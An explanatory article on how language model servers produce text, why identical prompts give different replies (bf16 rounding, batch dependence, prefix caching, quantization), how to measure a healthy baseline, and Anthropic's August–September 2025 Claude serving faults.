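# Numerical precision bugs and nondeterminism in production language model serving

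## How a language model server turns numbers into text

A large language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to work out what might come next. Serving the model means running that procedure for other people. A company keeps the weights loaded on accelerator chips in a data centre, receives requests over the internet and sends back text. The accelerators include graphics processors (GPUs) and purpose-built chips such as Google's TPUs. They compute with rounded numbers and process many people's requests at the same time.

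Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two different replies, even with random sampling turned off. Usually neither reply is worse. Occasionally a mistake in how the server rounds numbers or picks words does make replies worse, but because replies vary anyway, a single bad one is weak evidence of such a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly what happens between the prompt and the reply.

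### From prompt to reply

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

The request then joins a queue. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes what happens next in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. At each step, a scheduler selects a group of requests, the chip runs the model once for all of them and picks new tokens, and the program appends those tokens and checks whether any reply is complete. A reply ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token or a stop phrase set by the user, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

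One run of the model, called a forward pass, sends a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) attributes most of the time in every layer to multiplying those lists by the weights and to attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention uses two more lists for every earlier token, a key and a value. The chip compares the current token with each key, turns the comparisons into proportions, and uses those proportions to average the values.

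The forward pass over the prompt is called prefill. It can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and it computes a key and a value for each of them. The server stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Decoding then produces the reply one token at a time. Each decoding step runs only the newest token through the model, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and reads the whole cache for attention. A 500-token reply ordinarily takes about 500 steps. Each step needs the previous token as input, so the steps must run in order, and a single changed token early on can change everything after it.

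Even prefill does not always run the same way twice for the same prompt. vLLM can split a long prompt into chunks and spread them over several steps, and it can reuse cached keys and values if an earlier prompt began with the same text.

### From scores to a chosen token

At the end of the forward pass, the model has one list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the text so far. It also has a separate list of weights, *w*, for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, its raw score as the next token, the model multiplies *h* and that token's *w* entry by entry and adds up the products. Some models also add a small constant.

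Hydari and Iqbal work through this calculation for an imaginary customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. Their *h* has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5, while a real model's has thousands. The token for "look up the order" has weights 2.0 and 1.0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

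A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. At T = 1 the four tokens get probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the one with the highest score. Users request it by setting the temperature to zero. The temperature formula would then divide by zero, so servers handle this setting as a special case. vLLM's code, for example, switches to greedy decoding and turns off the top-k and top-p limits described below.

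At any higher temperature, the server picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A pseudo-random number generator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the server picks the token whose segment of that interval contains the number. Each segment is as long as its token's probability. In the example, a draw of 0.70 falls in the second token's segment, so the agent escalates the case instead of looking up the order. The generator is deterministic, so it produces the same draws whenever it starts from the same seed.

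Temperature changes how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 86.9%. At T = 2, it falls to 45.3%, and the probability of denying the request rises to 7.9%, from 1.9% at T = 1.

Long texts drift into incoherence when each token is drawn from the entire vocabulary. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues traced this problem to the tail of the distribution. The tail contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable, but together they carry enough probability that a long text will include some of them. Searching for the most probable text instead produced repetitive loops. So servers usually cut off the tail and draw from the remaining tokens.

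One way to do that is to keep only the k highest-scoring tokens. With k = 2, the agent above could only look up the order (75.9% after rescaling) or escalate (24.1%). Holtzman and colleagues objected that no fixed k suits every position in a text, because the number of reasonable continuations can range from one to hundreds. Their alternative, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens reach only 83.9%, so top-p sampling also keeps the third and drops the fourth. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds.

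Top-k is also the name of the operation that finds the k highest-scoring items in a long list. It takes time when the vocabulary is large and the scores are spread across many chips, so there is an approximate version that is faster but somewhat less accurate.

### Rounded numbers

All of these quantities are floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent identifies the two consecutive powers of two that the number lies between, such as 16 and 32, and the fraction gives its position between them. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can represent, and more fraction bits reduce the spacing between them.

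| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours from 16 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000002 |
| fp16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.016 |
| bf16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.125 |

Google's researchers designed bf16 for the company's TPUs. It has the same layout as fp32 without the last sixteen bits, so it covers about the same range in half the memory. Using less memory helps a lot in decoding, where the chip spends much of its time fetching weights and cached values. However, bf16 has only between two and three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which fp32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and which fp16 and bf16 both store as 1.

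In bf16, seven fraction bits divide the interval from 16 to 32 into 128 steps of 0.125, so logits near 20 can be stored only as multiples of 0.125, such as 20, 20.125 and 20.25. Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.09 and 20.15. Greedy decoding should choose the second, but both logits round to 20.125, so their order is lost. They stay distinct in fp16 and fp32. The result also depends on the rounding rule. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs round to the nearest value, while a chip that cut off the surplus bits would get 20 and 20.125 and keep the order.

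Either token is a reasonable choice in a tie like this, so the tie itself is not a fault. Greedy decoding typically picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary. A bug occurs when one operation compares the fp32 values, another compares the bf16 values, and the program relies on the two agreeing. This is a precision mismatch, and one caused some of the problems with Claude in 2025.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16, where the next value above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to the next value, so it rounds up to 1.0078125. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, their sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a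 + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

For these three numbers, fp32 gives the same answer either way. But the extra bits only reduce the problem. When Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits in fp32 too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short Python program that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different answers.

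### Kernels and shared batches

The chip carries out a forward pass as a long series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Many kernels contain a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. The logit of 2.5 above came from adding two products, but a logit in a real model would come from adding thousands. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making servers deterministic, identifies reductions in matrix multiplication, in attention, in normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a layer) and in the communication between chips that share a model.

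*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how a GPU computes a sum. The GPU launches many threads in blocks, the threads compute partial results in parallel, and the kernel then combines those results. The way the kernel divides the work determines the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

In each decoding step, the chip has to load the model's weights from memory, whether it is producing a token for one user or for fifty. Servers therefore group requests from different users into a batch. Ramani and Tantawi model the time for one step as α + Xδ, where X is the number of requests in the batch, α is the fixed time per step (loading weights, launching kernels) and δ is the average extra time per request. Each request's share is then α/X + δ, so a larger batch spreads the fixed time over more requests. It also makes every step slower, so operators trade the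 speed of each reply against the number of users a chip can serve.

Modern servers use continuous batching, in which completed requests leave the batch after every step and waiting ones can take their places. Replies vary a great deal in length, and short ones would have to wait for long ones if the server finished every reply in a batch before starting the next. With continuous batching, a single reply may share its early steps with three other requests and its later steps with forty, and the user cannot see or control this.

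The requests in a batch do not mix their contents. Gordic explains that vLLM joins all the sequences into one long one for the forward pass, and that attention masks restrict each sequence to its own tokens. Other requests in the batch can still affect the arithmetic, since many kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes.

### Three reasons for a changed answer

When the same prompt gets a different answer, the cause may be deliberate random sampling, numerical variation or a serving fault. (A provider may also have changed the model or the hidden instructions that accompany the prompt, but then the input or the model is no longer the same.)

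A language model server deliberately samples tokens at random when the temperature is above zero. A user can turn this off by asking for greedy decoding, or repeat the same draws with a fixed seed if the server accepts one.

Numerical variation means small differences in results that come from rounding and the order of operations, even when nothing is faulty. A different batch, type of chip or software version can cause it. It changes the logits before a token is chosen, so neither greedy decoding nor a fixed seed removes it. The text usually stays the same because the most likely token is well ahead of the others, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the variation can change which one is chosen. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%. The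 two replies differed from that token on.

A serving fault is an error in the serving system that makes its computation differ from the one the model defines. For example, the server might drop the most probable token from consideration or read the wrong entries of the KV cache. A false statement that the model learned in training is not a serving fault, because a perfect server would reproduce it. Numerical variation is not a serving fault either, because two servers that differ only in rounding are both running the model as accurately as their number formats allow.

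Harmless numerical variation and faults are clearly defined, but their symptoms overlap. A fault can be intermittent, and it can depend on the same changing conditions that cause numerical variation. Anthropic reported that one of its bugs could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling as a cause, but any remaining differences in output could still come from either harmless variation or a fault.

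The hardest faults to notice are silent, meaning that the request succeeds, the text reads well and no alarm goes off. Researchers define silent errors differently. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorts 664 bugs from the inference and serving phase by symptom and lists only 4 as "silent error", against 363 crashes. It lists another 121 as unexpected output, and some of these would also be silent in the sense used here, since a server can return wrong text without reporting an error. *Ekka* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors, searched the public issue records of vLLM and SGLang, another popular open-source server, and collected 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. Twenty were still open.

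## Why the same prompt gives different answers, and by how much

To recognise a serving fault, an operator must know how much a healthy server's answers vary. The operator can measure this, but has to choose which conditions to change during the measurement. That choice depends on what causes the variation, and the most common explanation is wrong about which condition matters.

### The thread-order explanation

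A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and they do not always finish in the same order. If a kernel adds each thread's partial result to a running total as soon as it arrives, the order of the additions changes from run to run, and the rounding changes with it. Yuan and colleagues describe this mechanism in the background section of their paper. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) also mentions thread scheduling.

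Kernels like this do exist. They use an atomic add, an instruction that guarantees that every thread's contribution reaches the total but not in which order. In the Thinking Machines post from September 2025, Horace He argued that atomic adds play no part in ordinary language model inference. His first piece of evidence is a test that multiplies the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random bf16 numbers a thousand times and compares the results. They agree to the last bit, even though the GPU rounds and runs many threads in parallel.

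The results agree because kernel writers can usually avoid atomic adds with little loss of performance. There are often enough separate sums for each GPU core to compute whole sums by itself. When several cores have to share one sum, each can add up a fixed portion, and the kernel can then combine the partial sums in a fixed order. The main exception is the backward pass of an attention kernel, which runs only in training.

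His second test multiplies a single row of numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. This difference is much larger than it would be in a real model because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000 and their products largely cancel. Running the script again on the same machine gives exactly the same difference.

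So this multiplication is run-to-run deterministic, meaning that the same program returns the same bits every time it is given exactly the same full input. But it is not batch-invariant, because a request's numerical result can depend on which other requests share its batch and how many there are. The full input to a server is the whole batch, and each user controls only one request in it.

Later experiments support He. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran every test sequence alone twice before batching it, and the two runs always produced the same tokens. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, sent requests one at a time with caching between requests turned off. Across ten configurations, the second run reproduced all 277,280 tokens of the first, along with their reported log-probabilities. If random thread order were changing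 the output, at least some of these repeats should have differed.

The thread-order explanation still holds in some cases. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists atomic operations in some libraries as a further cause, and He says only that most common matrix multiplications are deterministic. In Verma's experiments in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), repeated runs with the same attention kernels changed 0.86% of texts, a small difference that remains unexplained. But Bao and colleagues call atomic adds uncommon in modern inference, and Hydari and Iqbal also consider the thread-order account incomplete and favour batch dependence. Thread order is worth checking when the same request gives different outputs in identical batches, but it is a poor default explanation for ordinary variation on a busy server.

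### From server load to rounding

The chain of causes starts when other users send more requests. The scheduler then puts more requests into each step, so the kernels receive larger inputs, and many kernels divide up the work differently as a result.

A matrix multiplication kernel normally cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which does all the additions for that tile. In He's example, an output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers is cut into tiles of 128 × 128, which makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. To use the idle cores, the kernel can split each sum among several cores. Programmers call this split-K, because K is the usual letter for the length of the sums. If a logit is the sum of 4,096 products, one core might normally add them all, but with split-K two cores might add 2,048 each before the kernel combines their totals. This changes the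 order of the additions, so the last digits of the logit may change too.

Small batches can also change which instruction does the multiplying. Modern GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply a whole tile at once, and different tensor-core instructions may add up their products in different orders. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so a well-tuned kernel switches to a smaller instruction. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

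Attention has a similar problem. During decoding, each request contributes one new token, but that token may need thousands of cached keys and values. Doing the whole calculation on one core would be slow, so kernels split the cache into sections across cores, a method called split-KV. With 1,000 cached tokens and four sections, each core handles 250.

Bao and colleagues print the relevant lines from an attention kernel they examined. To set the number of sections, the code divides a target number of work units (528 for long contexts) by eight times the batch size, rounds up, and caps the result at 64. A long request therefore gets 64 sections when it runs alone, five in a batch of 16, and two in a batch of 64. As a result, the kernel adds up the same request's attention values in a different order at each of these batch sizes.

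Kernels choose from a limited number of strategies, so the same prompt can go through only a small set of alternative calculations. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the kernels used one strategy for all three. For one small model at a sequence length of 256, about 54% of the gaps between the two leading logits changed when the sequence joined a batch. At a length of 512, none changed at any of the batch sizes they tried. At 384, gaps changed in batches of 8 and 16 but not in a batch of 32.

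They also found that the typical size of the changes varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and batches of 64, so a busier server doesn't necessarily produce larger changes. A request gets different answers because the batch changes between attempts. This can happen on any processor, and Horace He expects it on CPUs and TPUs as well as GPUs.

### Experts that depend on the neighbours

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain a set of sub-networks called experts. A small component called a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the token then passes through different weights.

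Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert can take in one step. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that a token's experts can then depend on which other sequences the server is processing. This effect would remain even with exact arithmetic.

How much either effect matters is less clear. Verma ran one prompt in five different batch contexts and repeated the sweep five times. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model without experts, gave one distinct text, and the larger Qwen3-14B gave two. Of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two and gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8. Because the models differ in size and family and Verma did not record the routing, the result shows only that these mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive as Qwen3-8B. In an earlier single sweep, Qwen3-8B gave two texts and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four, but the repeated sweeps did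 not reproduce that contrast.

### How one rounding step changes a reply

Yuan and colleagues recorded a near tie in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

Those percentages reveal how small the original disturbance was. At temperature 1, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run, "know" was ahead by ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125. In the second, the gap was practically zero. And 0.125 is exactly the distance between neighbouring bf16 values from 16 to 32. The other candidates that Yuan and colleagues list, such as "need", kept almost the same ratio to "have" in both runs. So the numbers fit a very simple event, in which the logit for "know" landed one bf16 step lower and everything else stayed put. (This is an inference from the probabilities, but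 it is hard to see what else would produce them.)

After the replies diverge, they may still make the same point in slightly different words, or take different approaches to the problem.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the two leading logits have to be for batching to change the top token. They ran fixed sequences through Qwen2.5-0.5B in fp16, alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. It changed at 62 of them (0.19%), and in all 62 cases the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the positions were that close, and about 96% of those kept the same top token.

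The number format strongly affects how often the top token changes. On a single type of GPU, 320 of the 32,640 top tokens changed in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. The smallest nonzero change in the gap between the leading logits was 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. These ratios are expected from the formats' 7, 10 and 23 fraction bits. About half of the changes in this gap were exactly zero in the two 16-bit formats, because the underlying error was too small to reach the next representable value.

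Numerical variation also slightly changes the odds of sampling each token at higher temperatures. If one logit shifts by a small amount ε, its token's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)ε. For ε = 0.125, that is around 3 percentage points when p is 50%, and about 0.1 points when p is 99%. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern across four models and several Nvidia and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A model that usually gives one token a probability near 1 should therefore vary less in its replies than a model that doesn't, even on the same hardware.

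### How often whole replies change

A small chance of a changed token adds up over a long reply. If the top token changes at a fraction f of positions, and positions are independent, a reply of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With the rates above, a 500-token reply would stay the same about half the time in fp16 and less than 1% of the time in bf16. This probably overstates how often replies change, because those rates come from Wikipedia text, and a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it generates itself. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without the special training they propose as a remedy, 53.8% of the solutions differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32.

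Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

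Both birthplaces are right, since Queens is part of New York City. The first fork contributed little of the variety, because the 8 unusual replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts. The other 992 replies, which forked later, produced at least 72. With kernels that remove batch dependence, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is the best direct evidence that the batch was responsible. This was one prompt on one model, so 80 in 1,000 is not a general rate.

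Yuan and colleagues ran a broader study, testing four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming under 12 configurations, which were every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the other two models had a limit of 2,048. All results in this table used greedy decoding.

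| Standard deviation across 12 configurations | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning)** | | | |
| Accuracy on AIME'24, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Reply length on AIME'24, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Reply length on MATH500, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning)** | | | |
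| Accuracy on AIME'24, percentage points | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, percentage points | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Reply length on AIME'24, tokens | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Reply length on MATH500, tokens | 53 | 15 | 0 |

Much of the 9.15-point standard deviation on AIME'24 comes from the small size of the test. It has 30 competition problems, so each answer is worth 3.33 points and the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. If answers changed independently and at the same rate on AIME'24 and MATH500, the standard deviation would shrink with the square root of the number of problems, to about 2.2 points on MATH500's 500 problems. The measured value was about half that. The rest of the gap may reflect difficulty, because the model can still solve an easy problem when the wording of its solution changes a lot. Both standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from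 only 12 configurations.

Averaging over repeated attempts also reduces the spread. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the spread between configurations fell to 1.7 points for the same reasoning model in bf16. With 64 attempts it fell to 0.37, compared with 0.74 for fp32, so the remaining spread came mostly from ordinary sampling noise rather than the number format.

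The replies changed far more often than the scores. On MATH500 in bf16, the reasoning model gave the same reply under all 12 configurations for only 0.4% of the problems, and on average the replies first differed about 65 tokens in. The share of problems with identical replies was 14% in fp16 and 94% in fp32. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which computes in fp32 but uses less memory than standard fp32 inference.

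Their design mixes changes of hardware with changes of batch size, so it describes a varied fleet of servers better than a single machine. Software also affects the output. Verma switched vLLM between two libraries of attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, while keeping the model and the 256 GSM8K questions the same. About 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's texts changed, compared with 0.86% when the library stayed the same. The switch changed 39.1% of texts for a Llama model and 43.0% for a Mistral model. An operator who upgrades a server should therefore expect many texts to change, even if the upgrade introduces no fault.

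### Cached prefixes and four-bit models

The same prompt can get different answers even when nobody else is using the server. Prefix caching reuses the keys and values stored from an earlier request that began with the same text, and these may not match what the server would compute now. The server may have computed them one token at a time while writing an earlier reply, but without the cache it would compute them together during prefill, using kernels for larger inputs.

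Attention can also group its sums differently when part of the text comes from the cache. In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, so a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are in the cache and the kernel processes the other 48 separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest, and it adds up the results in a different order.

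Patodiya measured the consequences with 80 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model completes a job by calling software tools. Each task took around ten requests, and every request resent the whole conversation, which is the kind of work prefix caching speeds up. Decoding was greedy and requests ran one at a time, so batches could not vary. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and compared tasks run with and without the cache.

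Storing a model's weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory. Caching changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights, 59.5% with 8-bit weights, 82.5% with 4-bit weights, and 77.1% with 3-bit weights. Each percentage is an average over ten different orders of the tasks. Voss (2026), in *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust*, reported 36.2% and 75.0%, which come from Patodiya's earlier measurement with a single order. The 75% is the difference between running with the cache and running without it, but the article described it as the chance that an agent departs from its own previous run.

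Patodiya found that quantized models have only slightly more near ties, so near ties are not the main reason caching affects these models more. From 16-bit to 3-bit weights, the share of positions close to a tie rose by a factor of about 1.2, while the cache's effect on the gap between the two leading logits grew 4.9-fold. Most of the increase in caching's effect at 4 bits must come from the way llama.cpp computes with 4-bit weights, rather than from the rounding of the weights. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, keeping their rounded values but using the 16-bit kernels, caching changed only 33.4% of the tasks. Other programs may behave differently. In vLLM, cached and uncached runs differed in 62.5% and 53.8% of tasks for two 16-bit models, but Patodiya did not test vLLM with quantized weights.

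When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each attempt, cached runs repeated exactly, as did uncached ones, so turning the cache on does not make the server random. But users can neither see nor set that state. llama.cpp also has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. Repeating the same series of 4-bit tasks changed the results of 31 of the 80 with this second cache on, but only one with it off.

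These differences are more visible in long chains of requests, because one changed word in a tool call can alter the tool's output, and every later request then includes that output. On single maths questions, caching changed only 3.5% of the 16-bit replies, but between 41.5% and 48.0% of the quantized ones.

### Changed answers and worse answers

These rates don't show whether quality fell. To test this, Verma ran five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions with prefix caching on and off and graded the answers.

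| Model | Texts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.10 ± 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.90 ± 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.00 ± 0.55 |

Between a third and a half of the texts changed, but only a few per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong, and the switches in each direction roughly cancelled out. Patodiya found the same with 1,300 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, only one answer was right, 13 times the one with the cache and 7 times the one without it. The cache therefore had a net gain of 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +1.15.

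If a fraction d of n answers change between right and wrong, and either direction is equally likely, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). For Qwen3-8B, d is 2.9% and n is 200, which gives 1.2 points. The spread across Verma's five sets was 0.66 points, so random changes are more than enough to explain it. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, the same d would give a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so a two-point drop that would mean little on 200 questions would be hard to dismiss there.

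*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a case with more changes, in which up to 9.3% of GSM8K answers under one instruction changed between right and wrong from one run to another. That instruction later scored 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3% in three more runs.

The evidence so far suggests that prefix caching makes accuracy vary rather than consistently lowering it, at least on school maths. There is less evidence for other causes. Verma did no repeated test of this kind for batch composition or attention kernels. The one clean comparison between the kernel libraries gave 90.2% for FlashAttention and 92.6% for FlashInfer, a difference of about six questions out of 256. Patodiya's results show no consistent accuracy bias from caching. An earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu, which Patodiya cites, did find one, but the two studies used different models and questions.

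Larger gaps deserve more suspicion. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K score spanned 16.6 points across five serving programs, partly because of default settings that users could correct. Patodiya mentions a vLLM bug report in which accuracy fell from roughly 78% to 60% when prefix caching was involved, far from the balanced changes in the table. But a large gap alone does not prove there is a fault. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test swung by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Operators therefore need a baseline for the particular model and test.

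### Measuring a healthy server

A good baseline starts with a control that should show no variation. The operator sends each request twice, on its own, with the cache off or in a known state. If the results differ, something other than batching is causing the difference, and later comparisons will be hard to interpret. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty treat this control as compulsory for that reason.

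The next step is to vary one condition at a time and compare logits or probabilities before looking at whole replies. Fu and colleagues run each test prompt repeatedly, filling the rest of the batch with randomly chosen exam questions each time. They record the standard deviation and range of every token's probability, and stop at the first position where any run picks a different token, because after that the runs no longer share the same preceding text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty avoid this problem by feeding in fixed text, which also gives them thousands of comparisons from one forward pass. For the one model they checked, this method gave the same noise estimate as measuring during decoding.

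These measurements can reveal small numerical changes without anyone grading answers. They do not show what users experience, so the operator also needs complete replies to a fixed set of questions from several runs under realistic traffic. For each pair of runs, it helps to count the share of replies whose text changed separately from the number of answers that went from right to wrong and the number that went from wrong to right. On a healthy server, the text of many replies may change, but the last two numbers should stay roughly equal.

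Baseline measurements can easily be misleading. In the experiment described earlier, testing only 512-token sequences would have made the server look perfectly repeatable. Scoring can also go wrong. Patodiya's first scoring program accepted only the requested answer format and marked between 13% and 37% of uncached replies wrong for formatting alone, which roughly quadrupled the number of apparent changes between right and wrong. Verma's first comparison of attention kernels cut replies off at 256 tokens, so a model that scored above 90% with a higher limit scored just over 50%.

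The operator also has to measure the baseline again after changing the kernel library, number format, type of GPU or version of the serving program, because any of these can change the normal rate of differences. Ideally, the old and new versions should run side by side on the same prompts. If the new version contains a fault from the start, a baseline taken from it alone will include the fault as normal behaviour.

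## How a precision mismatch degraded Claude in August and September 2025

For about six weeks in 2025, some of Claude's replies were worse than they should have been. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. As they became more frequent and persistent, the company opened an investigation in late August and found three separate serving faults. It published an engineering postmortem on 17 September.

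One of the faults involved the choice of tokens, and Anthropic traced part of it to a single compiler setting. In 2024, a precision mismatch made some Claude servers drop the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The compiler bug, not the mismatch, harmed replies in August and September.

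### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic offers Claude through its own Claude API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are the large, medium and small Claude models.

| Date | Fault | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Token selection | Anthropic finds that its TPU servers sometimes drop the most probable token at temperature zero, and adds a workaround |
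| 5 August 2025 | Routing | About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests start going to the wrong servers |
| 11 August | Token selection | Engineers merge a change that traces the December problem to a compiler setting |
| 25 August | Output corruption | A misconfiguration reaches the Claude API's TPU servers and affects Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August | Token selection | New sampling code replaces the workaround and exposes the compiler bug |
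| 28 August | Output corruption | The problem ends for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 |
| 29 August | Routing | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | Routing | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Output corruption | Anthropic rolls back the change, which ends the problem for Sonnet 4 |
| 4 September | Routing | Anthropic deploys corrected routing logic |
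| 4 September | Token selection | Anthropic rolls back the new sampling code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Token selection | Anthropic rolls it back for Opus 3 |
| 16 September | Routing | The fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| 18 September | Routing | The fix is complete on Bedrock |

The routing error sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the most text a model can take in at once.) Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one probably would too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

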